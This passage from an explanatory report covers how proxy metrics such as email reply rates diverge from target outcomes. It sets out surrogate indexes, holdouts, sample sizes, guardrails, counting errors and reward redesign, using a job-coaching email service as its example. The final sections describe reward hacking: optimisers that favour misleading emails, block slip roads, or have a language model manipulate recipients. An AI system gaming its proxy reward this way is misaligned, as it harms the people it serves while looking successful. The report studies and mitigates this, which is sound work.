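| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 95.0% |

When the surrogate was valid, the surrogate index cut the typical error by about two thirds compared with using the checked people alone, while PPI++ cut it by less than a third. In another simulation, the surrogate index estimated an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was +0.41.

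Chen also tested using the index only when it agrees with PPI++, and found that the disagreement was often too small to notice. When 20% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, a statistical test of the difference detected it in only about 14% of simulations. A larger experiment makes the test more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's margin of error, so smaller violations can make the interval wrong.

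Chen found the same problem in a real email experiment. A retailer randomly assigned 64,000 customers to one of two email campaigns or to no email. Website visits were the surrogate and purchases were the outcome. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, and the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%. An index that values every visit at the average purchase rate of about 6.2% predicts a rise in purchases of 0.37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 0.50 points.

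Chen then ran 500 trials, each hiding a random four fifths of the purchases. The surrogate index was about 25% too low on average, and its interval contained the full-data result in only 7% of trials. The warning test detected a problem in 11% of them. PPI++ had almost no bias, but it was only about 3% more precise than ignoring the visits. The surrogate index's error was in the opposite direction from the coaching example because the extra visits were better than usual rather than worse.

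PPI++'s 95% interval contained the full-data result only 85% of the time in samples of 30,000 people from an advertising experiment where only about three people in 1,000 bought anything. PPI++ needs the checked people to be a random sample. When Chen simulated an effect that grew while people were joining the experiment, and used the first fifth to join as the checked group, PPI++ underestimated the effect by 34%. The coaching service should therefore choose at random whom to follow up, instead of using the first people to finish their sessions.

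### Learning from past experiments

A team can also test a proxy using past experiments, by plotting each one as a point, with the short-term effect on one axis and the long-term effect on the other, and fitting a line through the points. Because people were assigned to versions at random, free time and motivation can't differ systematically between groups. Participants in the workshop preferred this approach to learning from observational data whenever a company has enough experiments.

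Chance can still create a false relationship. Suppose the service runs 100 tests in which both groups get exactly the same email. Some groups will happen to contain more motivated job seekers, who both reply more and find more jobs. If the difference in employment between the two groups is plotted against the difference in replies for each test, the chart will slope upwards, as if emails that increase replies also increase employment, although the emails caused none of these differences. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by shuffling the group labels in real experiments and plotting the results.

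Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, give a formula for the problem:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + 2ω/M

Here ω is the covariance of the two metrics across individual users, and M is the number of users per version. In their clickbait example, highly engaged users tend to stay subscribed, so ω is large, but adding clickbait won't make anyone stay. In the basic settings of their simulation, with a million users per version, the two terms on the right are equal, so half of the apparent relationship is noise. With 100,000 users per version, noise would account for 91% of it. Running more experiments of the same size does not reduce this share, because each one adds the same kind of noise.

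The remedy is *experiment splitting*. The team randomly splits the users in each past experiment in half, then measures the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. Both halves have the same true effects, but a surplus of motivated people in one half does not make a surplus in the other more likely. This removes the 2ω/M term, and the 100 tests of identical emails no longer produce a slope.

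Noise in the short-term effects still makes a real relationship look flatter than it is. The team can correct this by comparing the short-term effects in the two halves, which shows how much of their variation is real. It can also run larger experiments or use only the experiments with the strongest effects, although a line fitted to a few extreme cases may be wrong for ordinary ones.

In the 15 Netflix tests that Chou later analysed alone, splitting the data hardly changed the relationship between effects on clicks and effects on plays, but those tests were very large. A coaching service with a few thousand recipients per test would have much more reason to split its data, though splitting can't supply long-term results the service never collected. A team also needs at least as many long experiments as its formula has short-term measures, and usually many more.

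### Testing the rule that picks the winner

A proxy affects people through the decisions a company makes with it. Chou and colleagues therefore test the whole *decision rule*, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in clicks". They estimate how much the main metric would have improved if the company had used that rule in all its past experiments.

Simply adding up the winners' measured gains would exaggerate the benefit, because winners are partly lucky. Chou and colleagues use cross-validation instead:

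1. Divide the users in each experiment at random into, say, ten groups.
2. Apply the rule to nine of the groups and note which version wins.
3. Measure the winner's effect on the main metric in the tenth group.
4. Repeat this with each group left out in turn, and average the results over all the experiments.

The test never uses data from the same people both to choose the winner and to measure its benefit. The resulting estimate is slightly pessimistic because the rule uses only nine tenths of the data.

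Netflix applied the method to 123 past tests of changes meant to raise engagement, such as improvements to its recommendation algorithms. One new rule was to consider only versions with a significant gain in either the old proxy or a new one, then launch the version with the highest gain in the new one. This would have increased the total gain in the main metric by an estimated 33% over the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. Netflix adopted the rule because the potential gain was large and switching took little effort.

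The method also changed the ranking of the candidates. In the simple calculation, this rule looked far better than one that used the new proxy alone, but after cross-validation the two looked about equally good.

A rule with good total results can still let harmful changes through. Chen simulated a company that ran 200 small experiments with valid surrogates. Deciding by the surrogate index roughly halved the losses from wrong decisions, compared with using only the outcomes known for a fifth of the people. When effects reversed in 10% of the experiments, the index still gave the best total result of the methods that predict individual outcomes, but the average number of harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16. A company that cares about its total gain may accept this increase, but it matters more when each harmful launch affects different people.

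### Combining the proxy with the main metric

If the main metric is available during the test but too noisy to use alone, a team doesn't have to choose between it and the proxy. Chou proposes a weighted average of the two, with approximate weights given by:

weights ∝ (V + (1 + z²)N)⁻¹ c

V describes how true effects on the two metrics vary and move together across past experiments, and N describes the noise in the new experiment. c contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the main metric, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. As the experiment grows, N shrinks and the weight shifts towards the main metric.

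In Chou's analysis at Netflix, the main metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. In tests with fewer than about 2 million users per version, it was best to use clicks alone. The best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays at 5 million users per version, and about 90% plays at 25 million. Chou estimated that above about 2 million users per version, the blend would increase plays more than either metric alone.

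The blend also limits the risk of approving changes that do nothing for the main metric. This risk rises with the size of the test when the proxy is used alone, but falls when the blend is used. In a small test, however, the blend is almost as likely to mislead as the proxy.

The coaching service may not need a blend to choose between A and B. If it sends 1,000 emails of each version, it can expect 30 useful replies to A and between 13 and 14 to B, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Following up on the replies takes more work than counting them, but the service can do it within weeks. It has more need of a proxy for jobs, which take months to appear.

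### The same metric, measured early

Workshop participants said it was often hard to find a better surrogate for a long-term metric than the same metric measured over a shorter period, which they called an *autosurrogate*. For example, a company that cares about viewing over two months can measure viewing over two weeks.

One reason is that the long-term figure is often a daily average that includes the early days. Another is that participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision, so they gave little weight to more accurate estimates of effect size. An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. Managers want to know why a complicated index has moved, and they lose trust in it if nobody can tell them.

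An autosurrogate isn't always available. A two-week test has no obvious equivalent of monthly active users, and one-off events such as travel bookings may be too rare to count. Participants also warned against relying on early revenue when a company can raise it in ways that reduce engagement, and on autosurrogates for new products or radical changes. Getting a job is a rare, one-off event, so the coaching service has no good short-term version of it. The service could measure short-term reply rate, but that would only predict later replies.

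### New kinds of change

Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of experiment it was learned from. A formula learned from notification tests may be very misleading when applied to changes in a ranking algorithm, and even to later notification tests if teams have started making different changes. For this reason, sending a notification every seven days could break a relationship that had held in every earlier test.

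Hartog and colleagues found evidence of such differences at DoorDash. For each metric in each experiment, they tested whether the link between early and late effects was the same in the 50 most similar cases as in the rest. The link differed significantly in about 77% of the tests, of which there were about 1,000. Their prediction method therefore matches each new experiment to past ones whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days, and learns only from those. On DoorDash's data, it was more accurate than predicting each group's outcome separately.

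Matching on early results can't detect every difference. A misleading subject line and a helpful one might both raise replies steadily for 20 days. Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing experiments that affect people through the same mechanism. This requires somebody to look at what the change does. Experiments on send times would then count as evidence about other send times, but not about a subject line that imitates an employer.

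Companies usually stop obviously bad changes early, so long experiments include few of them. A team that learns a proxy from those experiments therefore has to assume that the proxy predicts harm as accurately as benefit.

A single long experiment can expose a bad surrogate, although building a good one takes many. If a system will optimise replies, the most relevant experiment is a pilot in which it does so for a random group of recipients. The service can then follow up on a random sample of that group and compare them with people who still get version A.

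The pilot has to resemble the full system, because a learning algorithm changes with the data it collects. Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping the pilot's data separate may make the algorithm behave differently than it will after launch. A pilot that tries 50 subject lines might also miss a misleading one that a system trying thousands would find.

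## How can the divergence be detected while the system runs?

Problems can still appear after a good pilot, because the optimiser keeps changing its emails and people who didn't mind the first few may be tired of them by the twentieth. The coaching service therefore has to keep measuring useful replies after launch, with enough data to tell a real drop from random variation.

### How many emails a check needs

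A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each version:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here d is the difference the service wants to detect, and p is the average of the two rates. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the full formula, in which the 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as d. For the rise in replies from 4% to 9%, n is 16 × 0.065 × 0.935 / 0.05², or about 390.

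| Change | From | To | Emails per version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More replies | 4% | 9% | 390 |
| More unsubscribes | 0.2% | 1.5% | 800 |
| Fewer useful replies | 3.0% | 1.35% | 1,250 |
| Slightly fewer useful replies | 3.0% | 2.7% | 49,000 |

(If the service uses the starting rate of 3% for p, because it can't know the other rate in advance, the last figure is about 52,000.)

The last row is a serious problem for a fast learner. Suppose a version C gets the same 9% reply rate as B, but 30% of its replies are useful, so useful replies fall only to 2.7% of emails. Thompson sampling will favour C after about 400 emails, as it did B, and will then send A to only about 45 people a day. Because A's group is so much smaller than C's, it needs roughly 25,000 people, about half the usual number. Reaching that number at 45 a day takes a year and a half, during which the service loses about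 six useful replies a day by sending C. With an even split of its 2,000 daily emails, the service would have enough data in seven weeks, plus two weeks for the last sessions to take place.

If the learner moves to a new subject line every week, no single line will reach 49,000 people. The service can then only compare using the whole optimiser with using none, and it has to set emails aside for that comparison before the learning begins.

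The formula also assumes one independent result per person. Ten emails to the same job seeker provide less information than ten emails to ten people, because someone who ignores the first will probably ignore the rest. In a worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gives a required sample of 1,440 website visits, but allowing for repeat visitors raises it to 3,986. One of their real tests needed four weeks instead of one.

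### A group that the optimiser never touches

A permanent *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that keeps getting the old emails. It can reveal the combined effect of many changes, even if each is too small to detect alone. It can also be used to answer questions nobody had in mind when it began. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis and his colleagues used Facebook's holdout to study how ads affect users' welfare. They explain that platforms such as Facebook keep holdouts to measure the cumulative effect of their experiments.

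After an A/B test, Spotify often gives the change to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old version for several weeks. According to Schultzberg, this is long enough to measure retention at six weeks, for example, if not long-term retention. The delivery-app trial by Jeunen and colleagues kept 10% of users on the usual messages for 11 months.

If the coaching service holds back 10% of its list, it will send 200 old emails a day and can detect C's small loss in a little under five months. The better the optimiser is, the more useful replies the service loses by holding people back. If the optimiser raises useful replies from 3.0% to 3.3%, withholding it from 200 people a day loses 0.6 useful replies a day. The service also has to keep the old emails up to date and make sure nobody moves between the groups. According to Sigerson and colleagues, this kind of engineering work is one reason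 companies run few long holdouts.

A six-week holdout is often too short. At Pandora, the effect of ads on listening took more than a year to settle, though *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. Running a holdout longer does not always make the estimate more precise. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for the percentage change in sessions per user barely shrank over a month, because differences between users grew about as fast as the data accumulated. A holdout for such a metric has to include many users from the start.

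A holdout shows that something has gone wrong, but not which email caused it. It can also miss harm that reaches both groups. If angry recipients report the optimised emails as spam, a mail provider may start to filter everything the service sends, including the holdout's emails. Useful replies would then fall in both groups.

Earlier experiments can also distort a holdout. At Microsoft, one 47-day experiment changed how often people came back, and the difference persisted for about three weeks after everyone had returned to the same version. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reassigning people to groups for each new experiment, so that the effects of the last one are spread evenly across the groups.

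### What people have learned to ignore

A team at Google wanted to measure this kind of leftover effect. When a search page shows more ads, clicks rise at once because there is more to click on. Over the following weeks, people may learn to ignore ads, which Google calls *ads blindness*, or to pay more attention to them if the ads are good. A long A/B test measures the two effects together. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the site, often by more than the size of the learned effect.

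Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate the immediate effect of a change in ads from the effect of what people learn over time. The simpler one is to end the test and show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned during the test. But the team gets no results until the treatment ends, which can take months.

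The other method adds a group that gets the new ads for only one day. Each day, Google drew this group afresh from a large pool of browsers, identified by cookies, that otherwise showed the usual ads. On any day, the fresh group and the long-term group get the same kind of ads in the same season, so they differ only in what they were shown before.

The coaching service could do the same with weekly emails. One group gets A every week and another gets subject lines like B's every week. Each week, a small random sample of the first group gets a B email instead. Suppose these are the reply rates in week ten:

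| Group | Reply rate |
| --- | --- |
| A every week | 4% |
| Usually A, but B this week | 9% |
| B every week | 5% |

The immediate effect of B is 9 − 4 = +5 points, and the learned effect is 5 − 9 = −4 points. An ordinary A/B test in week ten would show only the net effect of +1 point, and the service might attribute the decline to a quiet month for hiring. The comparison should count people who have unsubscribed as not replying. Otherwise, the group that gets B every week will look better simply because its most annoyed members have left.

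The method needs a large pool of people. If 5% of the first group gets B each week, about 40% of the group will have had it after ten weeks, so new samples will include many people who have already had B. LinkedIn, which copied Google's design, used a pool of about 50 million members and gave them the denser ads only 0.42% of the time.

Google varied the number and ranking of ads in ten ways, and each time people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar pace. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the change was driven by the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. In 2011, Google changed the auction that ranks its ads to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, which gave more weight to their satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search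 pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures, and their experiments did not measure how advertisers would respond.

The learned effect can be much smaller than the immediate one, as Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, although most of the learned effects were still changing after three months. People who used LinkedIn least changed most over time. The study found no measurable long-term effect on the total number of likes, comments and similar actions, because active members account for most of them, but it did find an effect on the number of people taking any such action. A service that counts only total replies could similarly fail to notice that it is losing recipients who rarely reply.

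### Reading what comes back

Staff can detect a problem as large as B's with much less work. They can sort a random sample of replies to each version into four groups: useful, neutral, hostile, and requests to stop. They can't be certain a reply is useful until the session has taken place, but they can usually tell whether the person wants a session. "Which application is this about?" is a neutral reply, and if staff found many like it, they could explain B's success within an hour.

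According to the sample-size formula, about 11 replies per version are enough to detect a fall in the useful share of replies from 75% to 15%. The formula is rough for such small numbers, so 20 or 30 would be safer, and would still take less than an afternoon to check. Because B gets more replies, its useful share can fall without a loss in useful replies. To establish a loss, the service has to compare useful replies per email sent, which requires the 1,250 emails listed in the table.

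The service can also track this share, the ratio of target outcome to proxy, for each version every week. It needs separate figures because the overall share can fall when traffic shifts between versions, even if each version's share stays the same. For example, 75% of replies to A and 15% of replies to B are useful. With equal traffic, 33% of all replies are useful, but when B has 98% of the traffic, the figure is about 16%. If A's own share starts to fall while its text stays the same, either the recipients or their reaction to the email has changed.

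A rising ratio can also mislead. If the service makes it harder to reply, only the keenest job seekers will reply. The reply rate might fall from 4% to 2% while the share of replies that are useful rises from 75% to 90%. Useful replies would then fall from 3% of recipients to 1.8%. When a change affects a ratio's denominator, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the denominator separately or switching to a count per person.

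Staff should also read the winning messages. Anyone who knows what the service does could reject "Re: your application" as misleading without any data. In a similar example from Kohavi, a team told to reduce the 2% of searches that return no results can succeed by returning irrelevant ones. When Kohavi searched Amazon's Prime Now for "brochure paper" in 2016, he got paper for the bathroom. A person looking at that page would see that the search had failed, even though the metric would count it as a success.

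Reading the messages a system sends takes minutes when a bandit has picked one winner from 50 subject lines, but much longer when a language model writes a different email to each person. If the model manipulates only 2% of recipients, a reader needs about 150 randomly chosen emails for a 95% chance of seeing an example. Readers will also miss false claims they can't check, and reading an email once may not show that it would annoy someone receiving it for the tenth time.

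### People who never reply

Even under version B, 91% of recipients do not reply, so a service that studies only replies has no data on most of its list. Sigerson and colleagues describe a related problem called *activity bias*, in which short experiments include too many very active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

Surveying a random sample of all recipients can provide some of this missing information. Suppose 5% of the people who got A felt misled, compared with 30% of those who got B. About 37 answers per version are enough to detect the difference. If one person in ten answers, the service has to send one more email to 370 people per version.

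The people who answer may not be typical. If people who felt misled are twice as likely to respond, the survey figures will be about 10% and 46%. These would still identify the worse version but exaggerate the problem. The service also shouldn't email people who have unsubscribed, and they may have the most to complain about. It could put an optional question on the unsubscribe page, though those answers would not be comparable with the random sample.

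Guardrail metrics cover some of the people who don't click or reply, with almost no extra effort. Detecting the rise in unsubscribes from 0.2% to 1.5% takes about 800 emails per version, fewer than detecting the loss of useful replies, and the service doesn't have to wait for any sessions. Microsoft's system checks for large movements in guardrail metrics within about 15 minutes and can shut an experiment down automatically. In their trial on the tax-filing app, Jeunen and Wheeler recorded which system had sent the message that led to each unsubscribe, so that unsubscribes caused by the app's ordinary campaigns weren't attributed to the adaptive software.

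A guardrail metric may show no change only because the test was too small. Detecting a rise in unsubscribes from 0.2% to 0.3% takes about 40,000 emails per version. Adding guardrails also produces more false alarms. With ten independent guardrails and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one has a 40% chance of appearing to fail in a test of two identical emails. Checking every 15 minutes produces even more false alarms unless the threshold is much stricter, so very frequent checks are best kept for large, obvious failures.

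Schultzberg also recommends using several dissimilar proxies, since it is hard to inflate one without harming the rest. If a company combines them into a single score, he suggests tracking the parts separately and being suspicious when only one rises. For the coaching service, opens, clicks and replies are too similar, because the subject line "Re: your application" could increase all three. Booked sessions and the share of clients who return for a second session would be better measures to track alongside reply rate, because a trick in the subject line increases them much less. However, using more proxies means that some will occasionally disagree by chance, and somebody has to spend time finding out why.

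### When the measurement is wrong

Sometimes a proxy and its target seem to diverge because the software has miscounted one of them. Bing once added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. It slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Kohavi and colleagues traced the increase to the way browsers reported clicks. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled the report when the user moved to the next page, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of its reports. The delay gave more reports time to arrive.

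If people click 1,000 times and 30% of the reports get lost, the log shows 700 clicks. If the delay reduces the loss to 20%, the log shows 800, an apparent gain of 14% even though the number of actual clicks hasn't changed. The team could recognise the fault because Internet Explorer did not cancel these reports, so the increase appeared only in the other browsers.

Email open counts have similar faults. HubSpot records an open when a hidden image loads, but Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that Apple's Mail app can download such content in the background whether or not the recipient engages with the email. Suppose half of the service's recipients use this feature and all their emails count as opened. If a better subject line raises the true open rate from 20% to 30%, the recorded rate will rise only from 60% to 65%.

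Security software also clicks on links to check that they are safe. Mailchimp's *Unmasking Bot Clicks in Email Marketing Analytics* attributes about one in five clicks to such software when using basic detection, and close to half when using more thorough detection. These are internal figures from a company promoting its own filter, so they may not apply to other senders. Mailchimp warns that bots could decide an A/B test if one version happened to go to more corporate addresses. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely in a big test, but a learner that chooses a version for each recipient lacks this protection and might learn to favour whatever makes the scanners click.

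Scanners sometimes also follow the unsubscribe link, which can make a guardrail fail even though no recipient chose to unsubscribe. Levine explains in an internet standard that anti-spam software can unsubscribe people by accident, and that many senders add a confirmation page to prevent this. Replies are harder for a scanner to fake, but out-of-office messages can inflate the reply count.

Counting the users in each group of an experiment is a simple way to find many faults. In one Microsoft experiment that should have split users evenly, Kohavi found 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 500,000 experiments. In another Microsoft experiment, a new version of the MSN home page showed 16 rotating stories instead of 12, and engagement seemed to fall. The new version had 49.8% of the users instead of 50% because it had made the heaviest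 users so active that software misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the new version did much better than the old one.

Microsoft also runs *A/A tests*, in which both groups get the same version. If the measurements are sound, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference. A much higher share means something is wrong with the system.

Novelty can cause a false alarm even when the counting is accurate. When MSN made its link to the email service Hotmail open in a new window, surprised users seem to have clicked it several times. Part of the increase was a counting error, because more of the click reports arrived. The effect shrank but remained positive, and MSN kept the change. Kohavi and colleagues suggest leaving out the first week or looking only at new users, who never saw the old version. For the coaching service, that means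 checking whether people who have just joined the list respond to B as everyone else does.

### What to do when they disagree

Suppose replies have risen and useful replies seem to have fallen. The service can work through these steps:

1. Limit the damage. Stop the learner from moving more traffic to the apparent winner. If a guardrail has clearly failed, return to the old version immediately and investigate afterwards.
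2. Check the counting. Compare the sizes of the groups, then look at the results separately for each mail program. Kohavi warns that people tend to accept good results and investigate only bad ones, so the rise in replies needs as much scrutiny as the fall in useful replies.
3. Check the amount of evidence. Decide how small a loss would still matter and calculate the number of people needed to detect it. If the test is too small, split the traffic evenly and continue until it reaches that number, unless a guardrail fails first.
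4. Find out whether the effect is likely to last. Leave out the first week, and compare people who have had the new emails for a long time with people who have just had their first.
5. Read the winning email and a random sample of the replies to it. A plausible explanation makes it easier to recognise the same trick in another email.
6. Decide by the target outcome. If useful replies have fallen by an amount that matters, drop the version, however many replies it gets. If useful replies have risen and total replies have fallen, keep it. If the evidence still can't rule out a loss that matters, stay with the old version.

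Version B fails at the first step, because the rise in unsubscribes is likely to be clear after about 800 emails of each version. Version C may get through the first five steps without a clear answer. Its subject line might be only slightly misleading, and the service would have to send 98,000 emails to have a good chance of detecting the loss. The service may reasonably decide that detecting a loss of 0.3 percentage points is not worth nine weeks of testing. It should decide this before it sees C's reply rate, because after seeing a 9% reply rate it would be very tempted to call the loss unimportant.

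## Which changes to the reward or the system reduce the gap?

Dropping version B removes one misleading subject line, but a system that still learns from reply rate will favour the next one just as strongly. To prevent this, the coaching service has to change the reward or limit what the software can do.

### Putting a price on unsubscribes

Amazon once scored its recommendation emails by the purchases customers made after clicking through from them. Sending more emails could only add to the score, so the team sent more and more. This raised its score but spammed customers. Kohavi, who managed the email team at the time, describes this in a Lenny's Podcast interview, *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023).

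Amazon considered allowing only one email per customer every so many days. Instead, it estimated how much it lost when someone unsubscribed and it could no longer email them. The answer was "a few dollars". A campaign's score then became:

score = credited revenue − unsubscribes × value lost per unsubscribe

Suppose a campaign brings in $6,000 and 2,500 people unsubscribe. At $3 each, the unsubscribes cost $7,500, so the campaign's score is −$1,500. When Amazon began subtracting the cost of unsubscribes, more than half of its campaigns had negative scores.

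Amazon also changed its emails so that clicking "unsubscribe" stopped only that type of email by default, such as news about authors. Amazon then lost less with each click and learned which types of email people disliked. But the change also helped Amazon send more email, which people who click "unsubscribe" may not want.

The coaching service could do the same sum in replies. If each reply is worth one point and each unsubscribe costs c points, 100,000 emails earn:

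- Version A: 4,000 − 200c
- Version B: 9,000 − 1,500c

A scores higher than B if c, the penalty for an unsubscribe, is more than about 3.8 points. But Amazon's method might not produce a penalty that high. If the service values subscribers by the number of replies it still expects from them, someone who answers 4% of emails would have to receive 96 more, or almost two years of weekly emails, to be worth 3.8 points. If most job seekers leave the list within a year, the penalty is about two points at most, and B still scores higher. Rewarding only useful replies works better. A then scores higher even with no penalty for unsubscribes, because it gets more useful replies and fewer unsubscribes.

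Penalizing unsubscribes also rewards the software for making it hard to unsubscribe. If B hid the link well enough to bring its unsubscribes down to A's level, it would beat A however large the penalty was. The number of unsubscribes also depends on the mail provider. In MarTech's *Email retention after Gmail’s ‘Manage Subscriptions’ rollout*, a marketer reports that unsubscribe rates rose by 50% to 150% on average across a set of client accounts in the six months after Gmail introduced a page for managing subscriptions. These figures come from one firm, but they suggest that many people had wanted to unsubscribe before it was easy.

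*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends hard limits on opt-outs and complaints instead of trading them off against engagement. B would fail a 0.5% limit on unsubscribes however many replies it got. But a limit alone doesn't reward the system for reducing unsubscribes from 0.4% to 0.2%, so the service may want both a limit and a penalty for each unsubscribe.

### Rewarding the difference a message makes

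Instagram's click model sent many daily digests to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta replaced it with a model that estimates how much each notification changes the chance that someone will use Instagram:

P(active | send) − P(active | don't send)

These invented figures show how the two models can disagree:

| | Frequent user | Occasional user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of clicking | 40% | 10% |
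| Chance of using the app without a notification | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of using the app with a notification | 91% | 26% |
| Difference | 1 point | 6 points |

If Instagram can send only one notification, it goes to the frequent user under the click model and to the occasional user under the new model. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a notification, so Instagram experimented by dropping each eligible notification with a 50% probability. It trained a neural network on the results, then sent only the notifications with the largest estimated difference between sending and not sending.

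Compared with the click model, this substantially reduced the number of notifications, and Meta saw no decline in engagement. The company published no figures, so we can't tell how large a decline its test could have missed. Detecting the frequent user's rise from 90% to 91% takes about 14,000 such users in each group, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes.

Comparing emails without adjusting for who received them can put them in the wrong order. *Estimating Marketing Component Effects* found that the ranking of two email promotions reversed once the analysis accounted for the company's targeting. It also found that promotions that did not cut prices did slightly better on average than those that did, but this average hid harmful offers, such as free returns, among helpful ones, such as free gifts.

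In their trial on the tax-filing app, Jeunen and Wheeler found that the most effective policies often came from learning when to send nothing because another message would only add noise.

However, this remedy doesn't help with version B. Almost no one replies without receiving the email, so B still raises replies by 9 points, compared with 4 for A. Rewarding an outcome that can happen without the email, such as finding a job, would help.

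### Rewarding a forecast

Job results take months to arrive, so the service could use a forecast of them as the reward instead. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach at *The Boston Globe* to choose which digital subscribers to offer a discount.

The first experiment began in August 2018 and covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper chose 806 at random, giving those it thought likely to cancel a higher chance of selection, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers then used older records to build a surrogate index, which predicted three-year revenue from what subscribers paid and which sections they read during the first six months. They used these predictions to train a model to decide who should get the discount.

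The model selected 21% of subscribers for discounts, and the researchers estimated that following its selections would raise revenue by $40 per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). Risk of cancelling was the most important factor, but the model also selected some people with a very low risk.

Short-term revenue is a poor reward here because a discount costs money immediately. A subscriber who would have stayed anyway pays $15.52 less over the eight weeks. To earn that back, the newspaper needs discounted subscribers to stay an average of just over two extra weeks at full price, and those weeks may come much later.

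After 18 months, the researchers could compare three ways of choosing who got the discount:

- Choosing by predicted 18-month revenue did significantly better than giving nobody a discount, provided the forecast used at least two months of data.
- Choosing by actual revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount.
- Choosing by actual 18-month revenue did about $8 per subscriber better than choosing by the six-month forecast, but the difference could have been chance (the interval ran from $24 better to $5 worse).

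The forecast therefore lost little, if anything, compared with waiting another year. It is less certain that the forecast beat short-term revenue, because the researchers compared each with doing nothing, not with each other.

In July 2019, *The Boston Globe* used the model in a second experiment with 95,000 subscribers, adding a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and three more discounts. The resulting policy would give about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter only a thank-you email, and nearly everybody else one of the two smallest discounts. Yang and colleagues project a combined gain from both experiments of $4–5 million over three years. The newspaper's owner helped fund the research.

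The forecast can fail if the newspaper changes what the forecast's signals mean. Yang and colleagues give the example of articles that normally only very dedicated subscribers read. If the newspaper persuaded other people to read them, the index would wrongly count those people as dedicated. A system that chose which articles to promote might cause this error, but Yang and colleagues' system could choose only among discounts, a gift and a thank-you.

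Forecasts can also help decide how often to send messages. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes software that rewards the predicted long-term value of a notification. In a live test, the number of users who got more than 30 notifications in a day fell by 9.3%. The number who got none also fell, by 4.1%, so some people received notifications on days when they would otherwise have had none.

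### Limiting what the software can do

If staff approve every subject line before it goes out, the software can choose only among honest emails, so even a crude reward such as reply rate does less damage. But the service may miss good emails that nobody thought of, and staff can't carefully review thousands of emails a day.

A cap on frequency is easier to enforce. In the earlier email example, the software would send ten emails a week without a cap. A cap of three gives recipients the most value possible, a cap of one gives them more than half of that, and a cap of six leaves them no better off than if they had received no emails. The service therefore needs only a rough idea of the best number.

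Stopping the optimiser early can also prevent harm, though Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule lost much of the possible benefit. Another approach is to let the optimiser continue but penalise it for moving too far from a *trusted policy*, such as the way the service's staff already write emails.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how large the penalty should be. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy normally produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the trusted policy does. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars drive as humans would. But software that maximises average speed learns to block the slip roads, which keeps motorway traffic moving freely while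 drivers on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

For a system that simply chooses what to write, their method gives each new policy this score:

score = average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the trusted one. If the trusted policy writes each kind of email with probability q and the new one with probability p, χ² is the sum of p²/q over all kinds, minus 1.

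Suppose the service's trusted language model writes three kinds of email:

- Dull emails, 49.5% of the time, which get 2 replies per 100, of which 1 is useful.
- Clear emails like version A, 49.5% of the time, which get 4 replies per 100, of which 3 are useful.
- Misleading emails like version B, 1% of the time, which get 9 replies per 100, of which 1.35 are useful.

The correlation between replies and useful replies is 0.82, so reply rate looks like an excellent proxy. The figures below are per 100 emails.

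| Policy | Replies | Useful replies | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted model | 3.06 | 1.99 | 0 | 3.06 |
| All clear | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 87% clear, 13% misleading | 4.65 | 2.79 | 0.98 | 3.67 |
| All misleading | 9.00 | 1.35 | 6.57 | 2.43 |

With the penalty, the mixture in the third row has the highest score, whereas the optimiser would otherwise write only misleading emails. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy scores higher than the trusted one, its true reward is also higher. Recipients get more useful replies from the mixture than from the trusted model, but also 13 times as many misleading emails, because the guarantee covers only the average.

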